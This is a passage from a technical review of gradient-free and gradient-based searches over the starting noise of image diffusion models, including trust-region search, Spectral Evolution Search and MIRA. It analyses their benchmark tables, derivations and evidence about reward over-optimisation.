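| OC-Flow | 0.42 | 0.277 | 0.85 | 0.287 |
| Best-of-400 | 1.44 | 0.302 | 1.54 | 0.324 |
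| Zero-order search | 1.50 | 0.313 | 1.59 | 0.332 |
| CMA-ES | 1.56 | 0.319 | 1.67 | 0.344 |
| Trust regions of fixed size | 1.60 | 0.318 | 1.64 | 0.333 |
| Trust-region search | 1.62 | 0.322 | 1.66 | 0.340 |

Trust-region search was best on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and slightly behind CMA-ES on SDXL-Lightning, an eight-step version of SDXL. Letting the regions change size raised the scores only slightly. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the search took 227 seconds and 16 GB of memory per prompt, compared with 335 seconds and 25 GB for OC-Flow, which passes gradients back through 50 steps.

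### Does trust-region search stay close to ordinary images?

According to the project page for *Trust-Region Noise Search*, the results stay on the "data manifold", the range of realistic outputs that the generator has learned, because the search changes only the starting noise. This can't be a sufficient reason, because ReNO also changes only the starting noise, and even without gradients one can feed the generator an array of zeros and get nothing recognisable.

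What matters is whether the noise remains typical, and the perturbations in step 3 tend to make it longer. Each changed entry receives a random amount with variance ℓ²/12. If a share p of the d entries changes, the squared length grows on average by

d × p × ℓ²/12

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ℓ = 0.8 and half of the entries changing, this adds about 437 to a squared length of 16,384. The standard deviation is only about 42, so practically every candidate is longer than its centre, and picking the highest-scoring one can't reverse the growth.

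One such change increases the length from 128 to 129.7, which is harmless. There are 16 rounds after the warm-up, and 16 changes of this size would increase the length to about 153. Most noises will end up shorter than that, because not every round finds an improvement and regions that yield few improvements shrink.

Schweiger and colleagues found that a single change to every entry produced visible noise when ℓ exceeded about 1.6, but images stayed coherent up to ℓ = 6.4 if only 5 per cent of the entries changed. The two limits add similar amounts to the average variance, 0.21 for the first and 0.17 for the second. Eight successive changes at the initial setting would also add 0.21.

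The method restricts the size of each change but doesn't limit the sum of the changes over many rounds. No region can have a side longer than 2.4, and once ℓ reaches 2, at most 20 per cent of the entries may change.

Rescaling every candidate to the usual length would solve this. The published algorithm has no such step, although an appendix mentions that noise-search methods rescale their candidates. That remark is about CMA-ES, which needed rescaling because it started at zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 and would otherwise have produced noise a fifth of the usual length. If trust-region search also rescales, its candidates should look much like ordinary noise, because random perturbations have no pattern of their own. Repeated selection could still move the images far from typical output, as in zero-order search.

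### High scores without a second opinion

Examining the images could settle the question, but Schweiger and colleagues evaluate them only by the average of the reward that the search maximised. They report no score from a second reward model, no FID and no human ratings for the image experiments.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 rose by 7.6 points (cosine similarity times 100). DNO, which uses gradients, achieved the same increase in ten-minute searches on other prompts. A rise of this size doesn't prove over-optimisation, since best-of-400 gained 5.6 points using only ordinary draws. The remaining 2 points could reflect better pictures or flaws in HPSv2, and the target score alone isn't enough to determine which.

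Schweiger and colleagues show several images from SDXL-Lightning that scored highly on ImageReward or HPSv2 although they lacked the central idea of the prompt or had objects in the wrong places. Both rewards take the prompt into account, so over-optimisation without gradients is not limited to rewards for brightness and file size. Schweiger and colleagues blame the reward models and expect larger ones to reduce the problem, but they don't say how often it happens.

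Their best evidence that samples stay realistic comes from molecules, where the search had to match several chemical properties and a separate test checked whether the atoms had the right number of bonds. Without a search, 88.3 per cent of molecules passed. Trust-region search lowered this only to 85.7 per cent and best-of-N to 84.2, but OC-Flow lowered it to 68.0. This supports the claim for molecules, whose noise has just 291 entries. It is weaker evidence about gradients in general, because OC-Flow steers the sample at every step as well as improving the starting noise, and its lower pass rate may come from that steering.

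Searching reduced variety in a third experiment, on proteins with 50 residues. Among the proteins that passed a test of whether they could be made, the number of distinct structural groups per protein fell from 0.71 without a search to 0.30 with trust regions and 0.27 with best-of-N. Schweiger and colleagues acknowledge that their method settles on the most promising region and may not suit tasks that need varied results.

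## Spectral Evolution Search: searching only the low-frequency part of the noise

*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SES, a gradient-free method that changes only the low-frequency part of the starting noise, which varies slowly across the image. This limits the directions in which the noise can move, whereas trust-region search limits how far it can move in each step. The main aim is efficiency, because many changes to the noise barely affect the picture. Ye and colleagues also claim that the restriction prevents over-optimisation, but their evidence for this is much weaker.

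### Splitting the noise with wavelets

A wavelet transform separates coarse variation from fine variation while keeping track of where in the image each occurs. By default, SES uses the simplest kind, the Haar wavelet. It takes each 2 × 2 block of entries a, b, c and d and replaces them with one sum and three differences:

(a + b + c + d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2, (a − b − c + d)/2

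The sum is a coarse coefficient, and the differences hold the fine detail. SES repeats this step on the coarse coefficients, for four levels in total. Each remaining coarse coefficient is the sum of a 16 × 16 block of noise entries, divided by 16.

SDXL's noise has 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536 entries. Four levels of decomposition turn these into 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 coarse coefficients, which the search can change, and 65,280 fine ones, which it freezes. Raising a coarse coefficient by 1 adds 1/16 to every entry in its block, which corresponds to a square of 128 × 128 pixels in a 1,024 × 1,024 image.

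The transform is orthogonal, so it preserves the length of the array. It also turns Gaussian noise into coefficients that are independent draws from the same bell curve. Redrawing the 256 coarse coefficients therefore produces another ordinary noise array, at least before any selection.

### The cross-entropy loop

SES searches the coarse coefficients with the cross-entropy method, a standard algorithm that repeatedly fits a bell curve to the best candidates and draws new ones from it:

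1. Draw an ordinary noise array, split it and freeze the fine coefficients.
2. Give each coarse coefficient a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Draw 10 candidates from these curves, combine each with the frozen part, generate the images and score them.
4. Keep the five best candidates found so far (the elites). Set the mean and variance of each coefficient's curve to those of the elites.
5. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out. Then draw one last candidate and output its image.

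With 200 reward evaluations, the loop runs for 20 rounds. At each update, a smoothing factor keeps part of the old mean and variance, which is meant to stop the search from narrowing too early. Its default value is 0.00001, so it has almost no effect.

The output is a new draw from the final curves, not the highest-scoring image found. This makes little difference if the curves have become narrow, but if they are still wide, the new draw may be worse than an image the search has already scored.

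### What happens to the length of the noise

Averaging several good noises would shorten the result, but resampling from the elites' mean and variance doesn't. For one coefficient, let the elite values be u₁ to u₅, with mean m and variance s². A new draw has an average square of

m² + s² = (u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + u₄² + u₅²)/5

which is exactly the average square among the elites. Adding this up over all 256 coefficients shows that the new candidates have, on average, the same squared length as the elites.

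If selection has little effect on any single coefficient in the first round, the elites' squared lengths average about 256. About 51 of this is the squared length of the new mean, because the average of five independent draws has a variance of 1/5. The remaining 205 is spread around that mean. In later rounds, the mean accounts for more of the squared length and the candidates become more alike. This agrees with measurements by Ye and colleagues, in which the mean grew from zero and levelled off while the variance fell to a small value above zero.

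The total length would barely change even if this balance failed. If all the coarse coefficients fell to zero, the length of SDXL's noise would be about 255.5 instead of 256, and if they all doubled, it would be about 257.5. Both lengths are within the range of ordinary draws, so a length penalty like ReNO's would correct almost nothing.

However, the subspace still contains very unusual noise. If every coarse coefficient equals 1, the coarse part has its typical length of 16, but the average of all 65,536 entries rises by 1/16. An average of this many entries would then be 16 standard deviations from zero. DNO's test of the mean would give such noise a probability of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁶. SES makes these patterns hard to find by chance, but a reward that favours them could still lead the search to them.

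### Why low frequencies have more influence

To explain why coarse changes matter more, Ye and colleagues follow a small change to the starting noise through a deterministic sampler. They assume the change is small enough for a linear approximation and the network treats each frequency separately, as the best possible linear filter would. They also assume the power of the compressed images at frequency ω, written P(ω), falls as ω^(−β).

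At each moment the array is a mixture of image and noise, with weights α and σ. While noise dominates at a given frequency, the filter ignores what it receives there, and the change shrinks in proportion to σ. Once the image dominates, the change grows in proportion to α. The switch comes when the two have equal power:

α² P(ω) = σ², so σ/α = √P(ω)

Since σ is 1 at the start and α is 1 at the end, the total gain is

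G(ω) = (σ at the switch / 1) × (1 / α at the switch) = √P(ω)

and therefore G(ω) ∝ ω^(−β/2).

A real filter would switch gradually, but integrating the gradual version gives the same result. More simply, the sampler starts with noise that has equal power at all frequencies and must end with images whose power is P(ω), so it has to multiply the amplitude at each frequency by √P(ω).

For images encoded by SDXL, Ye and colleagues measured a β of about 1.29. A change to the noise at eight times the frequency should therefore have 8^(−0.645), or about 26 per cent, of the effect. They tested this prediction by adding equally large changes to eight frequency bands of SDXL's noise for 100 prompts. The effect on the result fell steadily as frequency rose, close to the predicted curve.

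*Spectral Evolution Search* calls the effect of high frequencies negligible, which is too strong for a remaining influence of 26 per cent. Its plain-language summary at ICML 2026 more accurately says that high-frequency details matter "much less".

There are also 255 times as many fine coefficients as coarse ones. Under the same power law, a rough integration over all frequencies gives the 256 coarse coefficients about 14 per cent of the variance in the compressed image, and the frozen fine coefficients the other 86 per cent. An average coarse coefficient still contributes about 40 times as much variance as an average fine one, so it is sensible to search the coarse coefficients when the search budget is small.

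The most doubtful assumption is that frequencies don't mix. If a coarse pattern makes the network draw a bird instead of a rock, the network will also draw feathers, which are fine detail. The derivation may be accurate for small changes but inaccurate when a search replaces the whole coarse part of the noise.

### Scores at 200 evaluations

The main comparison gave every method 200 reward evaluations per prompt, using complete 50-step images. For SDXL, Ye and colleagues used DrawBench prompts. Each column in the table shows results from separate searches that targeted that column's score, averaged over five random seeds. CLIP scores are cosine similarities multiplied by 100. Demon chooses the noise that a stochastic sampler adds at each step, and SMC (sequential Monte Carlo) repeatedly copies promising unfinished images and drops weak ones.

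| Method, on SDXL | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.22 | 21.16 | 27.34 | −0.14 | 32.07 |
| Best-of-200 | 6.35 | 23.77 | 30.86 | 1.54 | 43.30 |
| Zero-order search | 6.21 | 22.98 | 30.55 | 1.31 | 41.30 |
| SMC | 6.36 | 23.59 | 30.71 | 1.40 | 42.53 |
| Demon | 6.34 | 23.82 | 31.03 | 1.48 | 41.81 |
| SES | 6.55 | 23.97 | 31.45 | 1.62 | 43.53 |

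SES had the highest average in every column, but best-of-200 was close behind. Best-of-N raised the Aesthetic Score by 1.13 points and SES raised it by 1.33. The difference between their CLIP scores was smaller than the variation between SES runs. On FLUX.1-dev, SES reached an Aesthetic Score of 7.03, compared with 6.80 for best-of-N and 6.19 without a search. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, SMC had a slightly higher Aesthetic Score than SES (6.19 against 6.11).

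The gap widened with larger budgets. When Ye and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 evaluations with the Aesthetic Score on SDXL, best-of-N levelled off after about 200, while SES kept improving. SES would be expected to keep improving, since it builds on its earlier results. But as with zero-order search, best-of-N's limit on drift no longer applies after the first round.

SES also worked with six samplers. It reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.40 with Euler a, a stochastic sampler, and 6.49 with the default deterministic one. The coarse part of the starting noise apparently still has a strong influence even when the sampler adds fresh noise along the way.

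### Which restriction helps

Ye and colleagues repeated the Aesthetic Score search on SDXL with different parts of the method changed, again with 200 evaluations. The first row below comes from the main comparison. The default scores 6.49 here instead of 6.55, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

| What the search could change | Search method | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 5.22 |
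| 256 coarse coefficients (default, four levels) | cross-entropy | 6.49 |
| 4,096 coarse coefficients (two levels) | cross-entropy | 6.38 |
| 16 coarse coefficients (six levels) | cross-entropy | 6.29 |
| The full noise | cross-entropy | 5.96 |
| High frequencies only | cross-entropy | 5.84 |
| A random subspace of the default size | cross-entropy | 5.66 |
| 256 coarse coefficients | random search | 6.28 |

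The random subspace gives the clearest evidence for the frequency argument. It has as many adjustable numbers as the default but achieved only about a third of the gain, so the choice of dimensions matters, not just how few there are.

Searching only the high frequencies still produced about half of the default's gain, which again conflicts with the claim that their influence is negligible.

The cross-entropy search over the full noise scored a surprisingly poor 5.96, well below the 6.35 that best-of-200 reached using the same full noise. Five elites give very little information about 65,536 coefficients, yet the curves narrow anyway, so the search can settle before finding anything good. Outputting a fresh draw instead of the best image probably makes the result worse. The comparison therefore shows that this algorithm needs a small space, but not that searching the full noise is a bad idea.

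Random search in the subspace, with the fine coefficients frozen, scored 6.28, slightly less than best-of-200 over the full noise. The smaller space helped only when Ye and colleagues searched it with an algorithm that could learn from earlier candidates.

With six levels, the search could adjust only 16 numbers, which set the average noise in each quarter of the picture for each of the four channels. It still achieved 84 per cent of the default's gain. A very coarse adjustment can therefore achieve much of what the Aesthetic Score rewards, possibly by changing the overall composition, colour or lighting.

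### A cheaper search with approximate images

Making 200 full images per prompt is slow, so Ye and colleagues also tried scoring quick approximations. For SDXL they used a distilled four-step model, and for flow models they ran the ordinary sampler for 10 steps instead of 50. They still generated the final image with the full process. On SDXL the approximations cut the running time by about 85 per cent, and SES still beat the other methods when those methods used them too.

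The shortcut requires the quick model to rank noises in roughly the same order as the full one. *ProxySearch* (Kim and Lee, 2026) measured this for distilled versions of FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SDXL. It gave each distilled model and its full version the same 32 noises for each of 100 prompts and compared the rankings. With one-step models, the rank correlation reached 0.80 for simple properties such as brightness, but was at most 0.12 for the learned rewards CLIP, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score. With four steps on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation for these learned rewards was still below 0.16.

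This casts doubt on the explanation that the four-step approximation preserves the ranking, although Kim and Lee did not test the distilled model that SES used. Their results also do not apply directly to the 10-step version, which keeps the original network. Even with a poor ranking, SES may still improve the final score if the approximation reflects which broad changes help, such as better lighting. The search would then be guided by coarse properties and miss many of the differences that the full reward is supposed to measure.

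### The rerun of DNO

Ye and colleagues argue that gradient-based searches exploit fine-grained patterns that raise the reward without improving the picture. As evidence, they show four examples of DNO optimising PickScore on SDXL over 30 steps.

| Example | Start | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.81 | 23.82 | 23.96 | 25.07 |
| 2 | 23.46 | 25.54 | 25.10 | 26.83 |
| 3 | 22.53 | 26.05 | 26.07 | 25.57 |
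| 4 | 22.85 | 25.36 | 25.92 | 26.64 |
| Average | 22.66 | 25.19 | 25.26 | 26.03 |

PickScore ended higher than it started in all four examples, though in the third it peaked at step 20. But the images got worse, and Ye and colleagues describe unnatural noise in the textures that grew with the number of steps and eventually severely damaged the images. They conclude that DNO's penalty on improbable noise does not reliably prevent over-optimisation.

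The four selected images show that this can happen, but not how often. The result may also depend on the learning rate and the strength of the penalty, which the paper doesn't give. Tang and colleagues, who recommended tuning the penalty for each reward, had found no decline in the other scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The amount of optimisation also matters. By step 10, DNO had raised PickScore by an average of 2.5 points, close to the gains of best-of-200 (2.6) and SES (2.8) in the main comparison. By step 30, its gain had reached 3.4. The prompts may differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the most damaged images came from a stronger search than SES's. A fair test would compare images at the same gain in PickScore.

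The main comparison does not provide such a test because it leaves out DNO. Ye and colleagues explain that they chose methods with more stable image quality. The comparison therefore includes no average scores for DNO on the same prompts, and no cross-reward check of its images against those from SES.

### Does the subspace prevent over-optimisation?

Ye and colleagues argue that SES protects against reward over-optimisation because it freezes the fine part of the noise, and so cannot create the fine, unnatural patterns that reward models respond to too strongly. They go as far as saying that this physically rules out such patterns.

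Fine detail in the image can still change when the fine noise is frozen, because the network creates new textures to suit whatever the coarse noise leads it to draw. Two SDXL noise arrays that differ only in their coarse part are typically about 22.6 apart, compared with 362 for two independent draws. Yet changes of this size were enough to raise the Aesthetic Score by 1.3 points. *MIRA* gives examples of even tiny changes to the noise producing markedly different images for the same prompt. Limiting the noise can make some images harder to reach without ensuring that the remaining ones look natural.

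Some of the failures described so far are also coarse, such as turning a black duck white, oversaturating a whole picture or covering it with a single colour. A search of large blocks of noise might find these changes quite easily, because they require no fine pattern. Ye and colleagues did not report tests with brightness, darkness or small JPEG files as rewards, so it is unknown whether SES would prevent failures like the white duck.

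Another experiment used Qwen3-VL-30B, a vision-language model, to score images from 0 to 10 in the role of a photographer, an artist, a researcher or a designer. Searches for the researcher removed clutter from the background, while those for the photographer produced stronger light and shadow. Searching the same 256 numbers can evidently steer images towards quite different goals, depending on the reward. If the reward has a flaw at the scale of these changes, the search can probably exploit it too.

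The best evidence against over-optimisation is a cross-reward check. Ye and colleagues optimised each of the five rewards in turn and scored the resulting images with the other four. SES generally did better than the other gradient-free methods on these four scores as well as on the reward being optimised. This makes it unlikely that most of its gains came from errors peculiar to a single reward.

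However, when the target is one of the four rewards built on CLIP, three of the four checks also use CLIP, so a flaw in CLIP's representation could raise nearly all the scores together. The paper reports no human comparison of the images.

It is also unclear whether restricting the search to the subspace caused the good results. At 200 evaluations, SES raised its target score only slightly more than best-of-N, so it may have caused little damage because it had not optimised very hard. The tests with 1,000 evaluations would be more informative, but Ye and colleagues report the target score and a few selected images for those tests, not the other rewards.

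The ablation has the same limitation because it compares coarse, fine and full-space searches only by the Aesthetic Score they were maximising. If the low-frequency subspace prevents over-optimisation, the fine and full-space searches should lower the other rewards more for the same gain in Aesthetic Score, but the table does not report those rewards.

Running a gradient-based search in the same subspace would distinguish between the two explanations. This would be easy because the wavelet transform is orthogonal. DNO could calculate its usual gradient for the starting noise, discard the 65,280 fine components and update the remaining 256. If the images stayed natural at high scores, the subspace would probably be responsible. Otherwise, SES's better results would have to come from something else, such as its weaker optimisation. Ye and colleagues did not run this experiment, so it is still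 unclear whether high frequencies cause the failures of gradient-based search.

SES's effect on variety is slightly better documented. Ye and colleagues used a perceptual distance called LPIPS to measure how different the images looked from one another as the Aesthetic Score rose. SES kept more variety at a given score than methods that copy and discard unfinished images. It may not have preserved all the variety of ordinary draws, though, because candidates within a run become more similar as the curves narrow.

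### Later work

SES has not yet been independently replicated. Its code is available in DiffSynth-Studio, an open-source toolkit for image generation. A tutorial in the toolkit's *Inference Optimization Techniques* runs SES on FLUX.2-klein, a newer four-step generator. With 50 evaluations for the prompt "sketch, a cat", SES reached a higher PickScore than best-of-50. This shows that the code works on another generator, but a test with one prompt and one reward is not enough to confirm the paper's results.

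Later papers mostly use baselines other than SES. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) compares its trained method with best-of-N, ReNO and ZeNO, a gradient-free search. It includes two rewards that ignore the prompt, the Aesthetic Score and JPEG compressibility, and uses ImageReward and LPIPS to check for over-optimisation. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* also uses ZeNO as its example of a search run separately for each image. Either paper would have been a suitable place to test SES independently, under settings chosen by other researchers.

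*Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (Chang and Ye, 2026) presents ZeNOVA, a newer gradient-free method that restricts the search differently. It can change all frequencies but updates the noise's direction and length separately. Each round, it scores altered copies of the noise to estimate which way to move, then moves the noise along the surface of a sphere. A separate update pulls the length towards its typical value. The alterations start large and gradually shrink.

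They tested it with a more informative cross-reward check than most of those for SES. When ImageReward was the target, they checked the images with PickScore, and vice versa, so the target and the check used different underlying networks. These are the results for SDXL-Turbo, where only ReNO and ORIGEN follow the gradient.

| Method | ImageReward (target) | PickScore (check) | PickScore (target) | ImageReward (check) |
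|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1.05 | 22.88 | 21.54 | 0.53 |
| Best-of-N | 1.69 | 23.28 | 23.19 | 0.89 |
| ReNO | 1.74 | 22.96 | 25.10 | 0.78 |
| ORIGEN | 1.82 | 21.18 | 24.23 | 0.93 |
| ZeNOVA | 1.81 | 23.36 | 23.46 | 1.03 |

ZeNOVA did best on both checks without having the highest target score. The comparison puts ReNO at a disadvantage, because here it maximised a single reward for 400 or 800 updates instead of combining four rewards for 50. In this table, ReNO's images still usually scored higher on the check than ordinary images. On DMD2, another distilled version of SDXL, ReNO's images scored below ordinary ones on PickScore when ImageReward was the target (20.99 against 21.43), while ZeNOVA's rose to 22.40.

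The geometric restriction also made the search more effective. ZeNOVA occasionally jumps to entirely new noises and gradually shrinks its alterations. Without these two features, its ImageReward on SDXL-Turbo fell from 1.81 to 1.70, about the same as best-of-N. It fell to 1.40 when the separate treatment of direction and length was removed too. Chang and Ye found that inaccurate estimates from a small number of scored images could push the noise away from its typical length and ruin the picture. SES largely avoids this failure by resampling at the elites' average squared length and freezing more than 99 per cent of the coefficients.

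## MIRA: penalising drift in the images instead of in the noise

Spectral Evolution Search restricts which parts of the noise a search can change, while MIRA tries to restrict the images. In *MIRA*, a preprint from October 2025, Kevin Zhai and colleagues argue that restricting the noise can't prevent over-optimisation, because a tiny change to the noise can produce a very different image. Their method follows the reward's gradient through a full sampler, as DNO does, and subtracts a penalty intended to keep the images close to those from the original noise. People and GPT-4o often preferred MIRA's images to DNO's. However, the penalty doesn't measure distance between images. For learned rewards, MIRA also raised the target score less than best-of-50 did.

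### Do similar noises give similar images?

The proof uses a toy sampler in which a single number x stands for the image. Each step multiplies x by θ and adds fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ²:

x_{t−1} = θ x_t + ε_t

After T steps from a starting value z, the result has mean θ^T z and variance σ²(θ^{2T} − 1)/(θ² − 1). The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance. For starting values z₁ and z₂, this gives

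KL = θ^{2T}(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ^{2T} − 1)) × (z₁ − z₂)²

Zhai and colleagues point out that θ can be arbitrarily large, so the distance between two noises puts no general limit on the divergence between their results.

But for any fixed θ, the divergence falls to zero as the two noises get closer. With σ = 1, 50 steps and noises 0.1 apart, it is about 0.001 nats for θ = 1.1 and 50 nats for θ = 100. But at θ = 100 the results would have a variance of about 10¹⁹⁶, whereas a real sampler has to produce ordinary images. The proof therefore shows that sensitivity depends on the generator, but not that real generators are too sensitive for a noise penalty to work.

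It also doesn't address the penalty that DNO uses. Zhai and colleagues describe DNO as limiting the size of the noise updates, but Tang and colleagues penalise improbable noise, however far it is from the start. Distance and improbability can be very different. Two independent draws of noise are far apart and give different pictures, but both pictures are ordinary. Two nearly identical noises can also give different but equally ordinary pictures, so a large change in the image isn't necessarily drift.

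One kind of noise constraint does limit drift. *Noise Hypernetworks* uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, which implies that passing two distributions of noise through the same generator can't increase the KL divergence between them. So if the noise that a search returns is close in distribution to Gaussian noise, the resulting images must be at least as close in distribution to ordinary images. Best-of-N has this guarantee, but DNO's penalty doesn't provide it because it tests only a few statistics of each array. This suggests that existing noise penalties may be too weak, which is a narrower claim than the one in *MIRA*.

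DNO's images are better evidence for the narrower claim. Given the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and the Aesthetic Score as target, DNO produced a high-scoring image without a fly, even though Zhai and colleagues normally ran it with its noise penalty on.

### Deriving the penalty

Let z₀ be the original noise and z the noise after some updates. MIRA aims to maximise

R(x_0) − β × KL[p(x_0 | z) ‖ p(x_0 | z₀)]

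where p(x_0 | z) is the distribution of images that the generator produces from z for the given prompt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can calculate this divergence directly for images, so Zhai and colleagues replace it in three steps.

First, MIRA uses the whole path of partly denoised images instead of the final image alone. The divergence between paths is an upper bound on the divergence between final images.

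Second, they write out the probability of a path. Each step of a stochastic sampler draws x_t from a Gaussian with mean μ_t and variance σ_t², so the log-probability of x_t is −‖x_t − μ_t‖²/(2σ_t²) plus a constant.

Third, they express this through the score, which in this field means the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the image and has nothing to do with a reward model's score. For a Gaussian step, the score is s_t = −(x_t − μ_t)/σ_t², so the log-probability becomes −σ_t²‖s_t‖²/2. Subtracting the two paths' log-probabilities and absorbing the factor of ½ into β gives the penalty

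β × (S₀ − S), where S = Σ σ_t² ‖s_t‖²

and S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. The algorithm is then short:

1. Draw the noise z₀, run the sampler and record S₀.
2. Run the sampler on the current noise z to get an image and its sum S.
3. Compute the loss −R + β(S₀ − S).
4. Change z in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 2.

In the experiments, MIRA ran for 50 iterations of 100 sampling steps each, which took about five minutes per image on an A100 GPU. Like DNO, it adjusted both the starting noise and the noise added during sampling.

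### Why the penalty is not a distance

Unlike a true KL divergence, the penalty S₀ − S can be negative, and it can be zero even when the two distributions differ. If S₀ is 1,000 and β is 0.2, a noise with S = 900 has a penalty of 20, but one with S = 1,100 gets a bonus of 20. An unrelated picture whose sum is also 1,000 has no penalty.

The gradient formula shows this too. S₀ is a constant, so the penalty only pushes S upwards at each update, and nothing in the loss pulls the image back towards the original. The original noise influences the search only as its starting point.

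The problem arises because the derivation evaluates both scores on the same path, while the algorithm compares two separate paths. Doing the calculation on one path would give a much simpler answer. If only the starting noise changes, every step after the first follows the same rule for both starting noises, so those steps cancel. The divergence between paths is then exactly

‖μ(z) − μ(z₀)‖² / (2σ²)

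where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the first step. This is a genuine squared distance, and it needs only one pass through the network for each noise. It would not work for the experiments as run, however, because they also optimise the noise added at later steps. Once all the noise is fixed, each input gives a single image, and the KL divergence between two different single images is infinite.

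Another problem is that, on the path the sampler takes, x_t − μ_t is the noise it has just added, σ_t z_t. Substituting this into the score formula gives σ_t²‖s_t‖² = ‖z_t‖², so S would be the total squared length of the added noise. The penalty would then be another noise-space term, and a harmful one, because it would reward longer noise. Zhai and colleagues refer to the model's score functions, so they probably use the network's score estimates, which depend on the image. Even then, the penalty compares only the estimates' lengths, not their directions.

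A direct comparison would subtract the vectors before measuring their length. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method that changes the network's noise estimates directly. It measures the distance between each altered estimate and the network's own, divided by the length of the network's own estimate. Pulling the altered estimates back towards the network's own reduced the average difference from 0.43 to 0.12 and FID from 236 to 131, close to the 135 of ordinary images.

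MIRA's penalty could still help in practice, whether or not the theory behind it holds. If over-optimised images usually have smaller score norms than ordinary ones, pushing the norms up will discourage such images.

### Measured drift

Zhai and colleagues tracked S₀ − S over 50 iterations, averaged across 45 prompts that each named one animal. The difference grew substantially for DNO, so DNO's score norms did fall, but it stayed near zero for MIRA. They attribute occasional negative values to sampling error, but the formula can give negative values without any error. The test also provides little evidence about MIRA's images, because MIRA optimises this quantity.

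CMMD is a more independent measure. It compares two sets of images by the distance between the distributions of their CLIP vectors. *M3-Score* (2026) explains that it needs fewer images than FID and doesn't assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution. MIRA's images stayed closer than DNO's to the generator's usual output, with a CMMD of 0.063 against 0.281 when each set was compared with 900 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 20 for each prompt.

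It may have done so by improving its target less. The table shows the average target score on the animal prompts when each method optimised each reward separately. The HPSv2 score is the plain cosine similarity.

| Method | Time per image | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | HPSv2 | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.04 min | 5.37 | 20.39 | 0.278 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-50 | 1.64 min | 6.11 | 21.37 | 0.321 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
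| DNO | 5 min | 9.04 | 25.57 | 0.287 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| MIRA | 5 min | 5.65 | 21.16 | 0.285 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

With the Aesthetic Score, MIRA gained 8 per cent as much as DNO and less than half as much as best-of-50, and it took three times as long as best-of-50. In Tang and colleagues' own tests, DNO passed MIRA's score after one minute. Stopping DNO early might therefore have given similar images with less computation. Comparing the two methods at equal reward, as *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) does for fine-tuned generators, would settle this.

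DNO's HPSv2 gain was also surprisingly small, at 0.9 points (cosine times 100) in five minutes. Best-of-50 gained 4.3, and Tang and colleagues reported a gain of 4.6 for DNO in the same time. The settings may have suited this reward badly, so the result is weak evidence of how far DNO can raise HPSv2.

When Zhai and colleagues increased the number of sampling steps, DNO's Aesthetic Score kept rising while MIRA's stayed almost flat. They take this as another sign of reward hacking, but each extra step also adds another noise array to optimise, so the rise alone doesn't show that the images got worse.

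### Brightness, darkness and the strength of the penalty

The brightness and darkness tests give better evidence that the penalty does more than slow the search. MIRA kept 87 per cent of DNO's gain in brightness and 84 per cent of its gain in darkness, so it had optimised both targets almost as far as DNO. In the example images for darkness, DNO's pictures were almost completely black and no longer showed the white cat in the prompt, while MIRA's still did. For brightness, DNO turned pictures of black animals almost entirely white. GPT-4o chose MIRA's images over DNO's for 78 per cent of the animal prompts when the target was brightness and 64 per cent when it was darkness.

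The rewards were still not exactly equal. The last part of DNO's reward gain may have caused much of the damage to the image, since a picture that is already very dark can become darker only by losing what is left of the cat.

Raising β lowered the darkness reward and raised CLIPScore, used here to check prompt adherence. The search still exploited the reward when β was too small and hardly improved it when β was too large. β was set to 0.2 for the Aesthetic Score, 0.5 for HPSv2 and PickScore, 0.8 for darkness and 1 for brightness, so MIRA needs tuning for each reward, just as DNO does. Zhai and colleagues note that stopping early would also raise CLIPScore at the cost of reward, but they don't report whether MIRA gives a better CLIPScore at the same reward.

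With the Aesthetic Score as the target, MIRA had the highest CLIPScore of the eight methods in the comparison, at 25.96. Best-of-50 scored 24.07 and DNO 22.96. This agrees with the example of the missing fly. But the comparison doesn't include ordinary images, so it isn't clear whether MIRA improved prompt adherence or only preserved it.

### What people preferred

In the first of three user studies, people chose MIRA's images over DNO's 80.30 per cent of the time. Both methods had optimised the Aesthetic Score on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the other two studies, the methods optimised HPSv2 on the first 50 prompts of its benchmark. People preferred MIRA to DNO 55.75 per cent of the time on SDXL, and to ReNO 63.35 per cent of the time on SDXL-Turbo.

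Participants saw the images side by side in random order and chose the one they would rather get for the prompt. They could also answer "neither/both", which counted as half a win. Zhai and colleagues limited the study to 100 volunteers and 50 images.

Many votes on a few images can give a precise average for those images without showing much about others. If people largely agreed about each pair, the standard error for new prompts would be about 7 percentage points with 50 pairs. The 80.30 per cent result is about four standard errors above an even split. The SDXL result, 55.75 per cent, is less than one standard error above it and so is weak evidence of any difference. The result against ReNO is somewhat stronger evidence.

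The studies also leave out the most informative comparisons, which would have tested whether people preferred MIRA's images to ordinary ones or to those from best-of-50. In the first study, DNO had pushed the Aesthetic Score to about 9, where over-optimisation was likely, so beating it shows that MIRA avoided severe damage.

DNO looks better in a test by Zhang and colleagues, who used HPSv2 as the target on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 400 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. The last four columns before the human ratings are scores that the search did not use.

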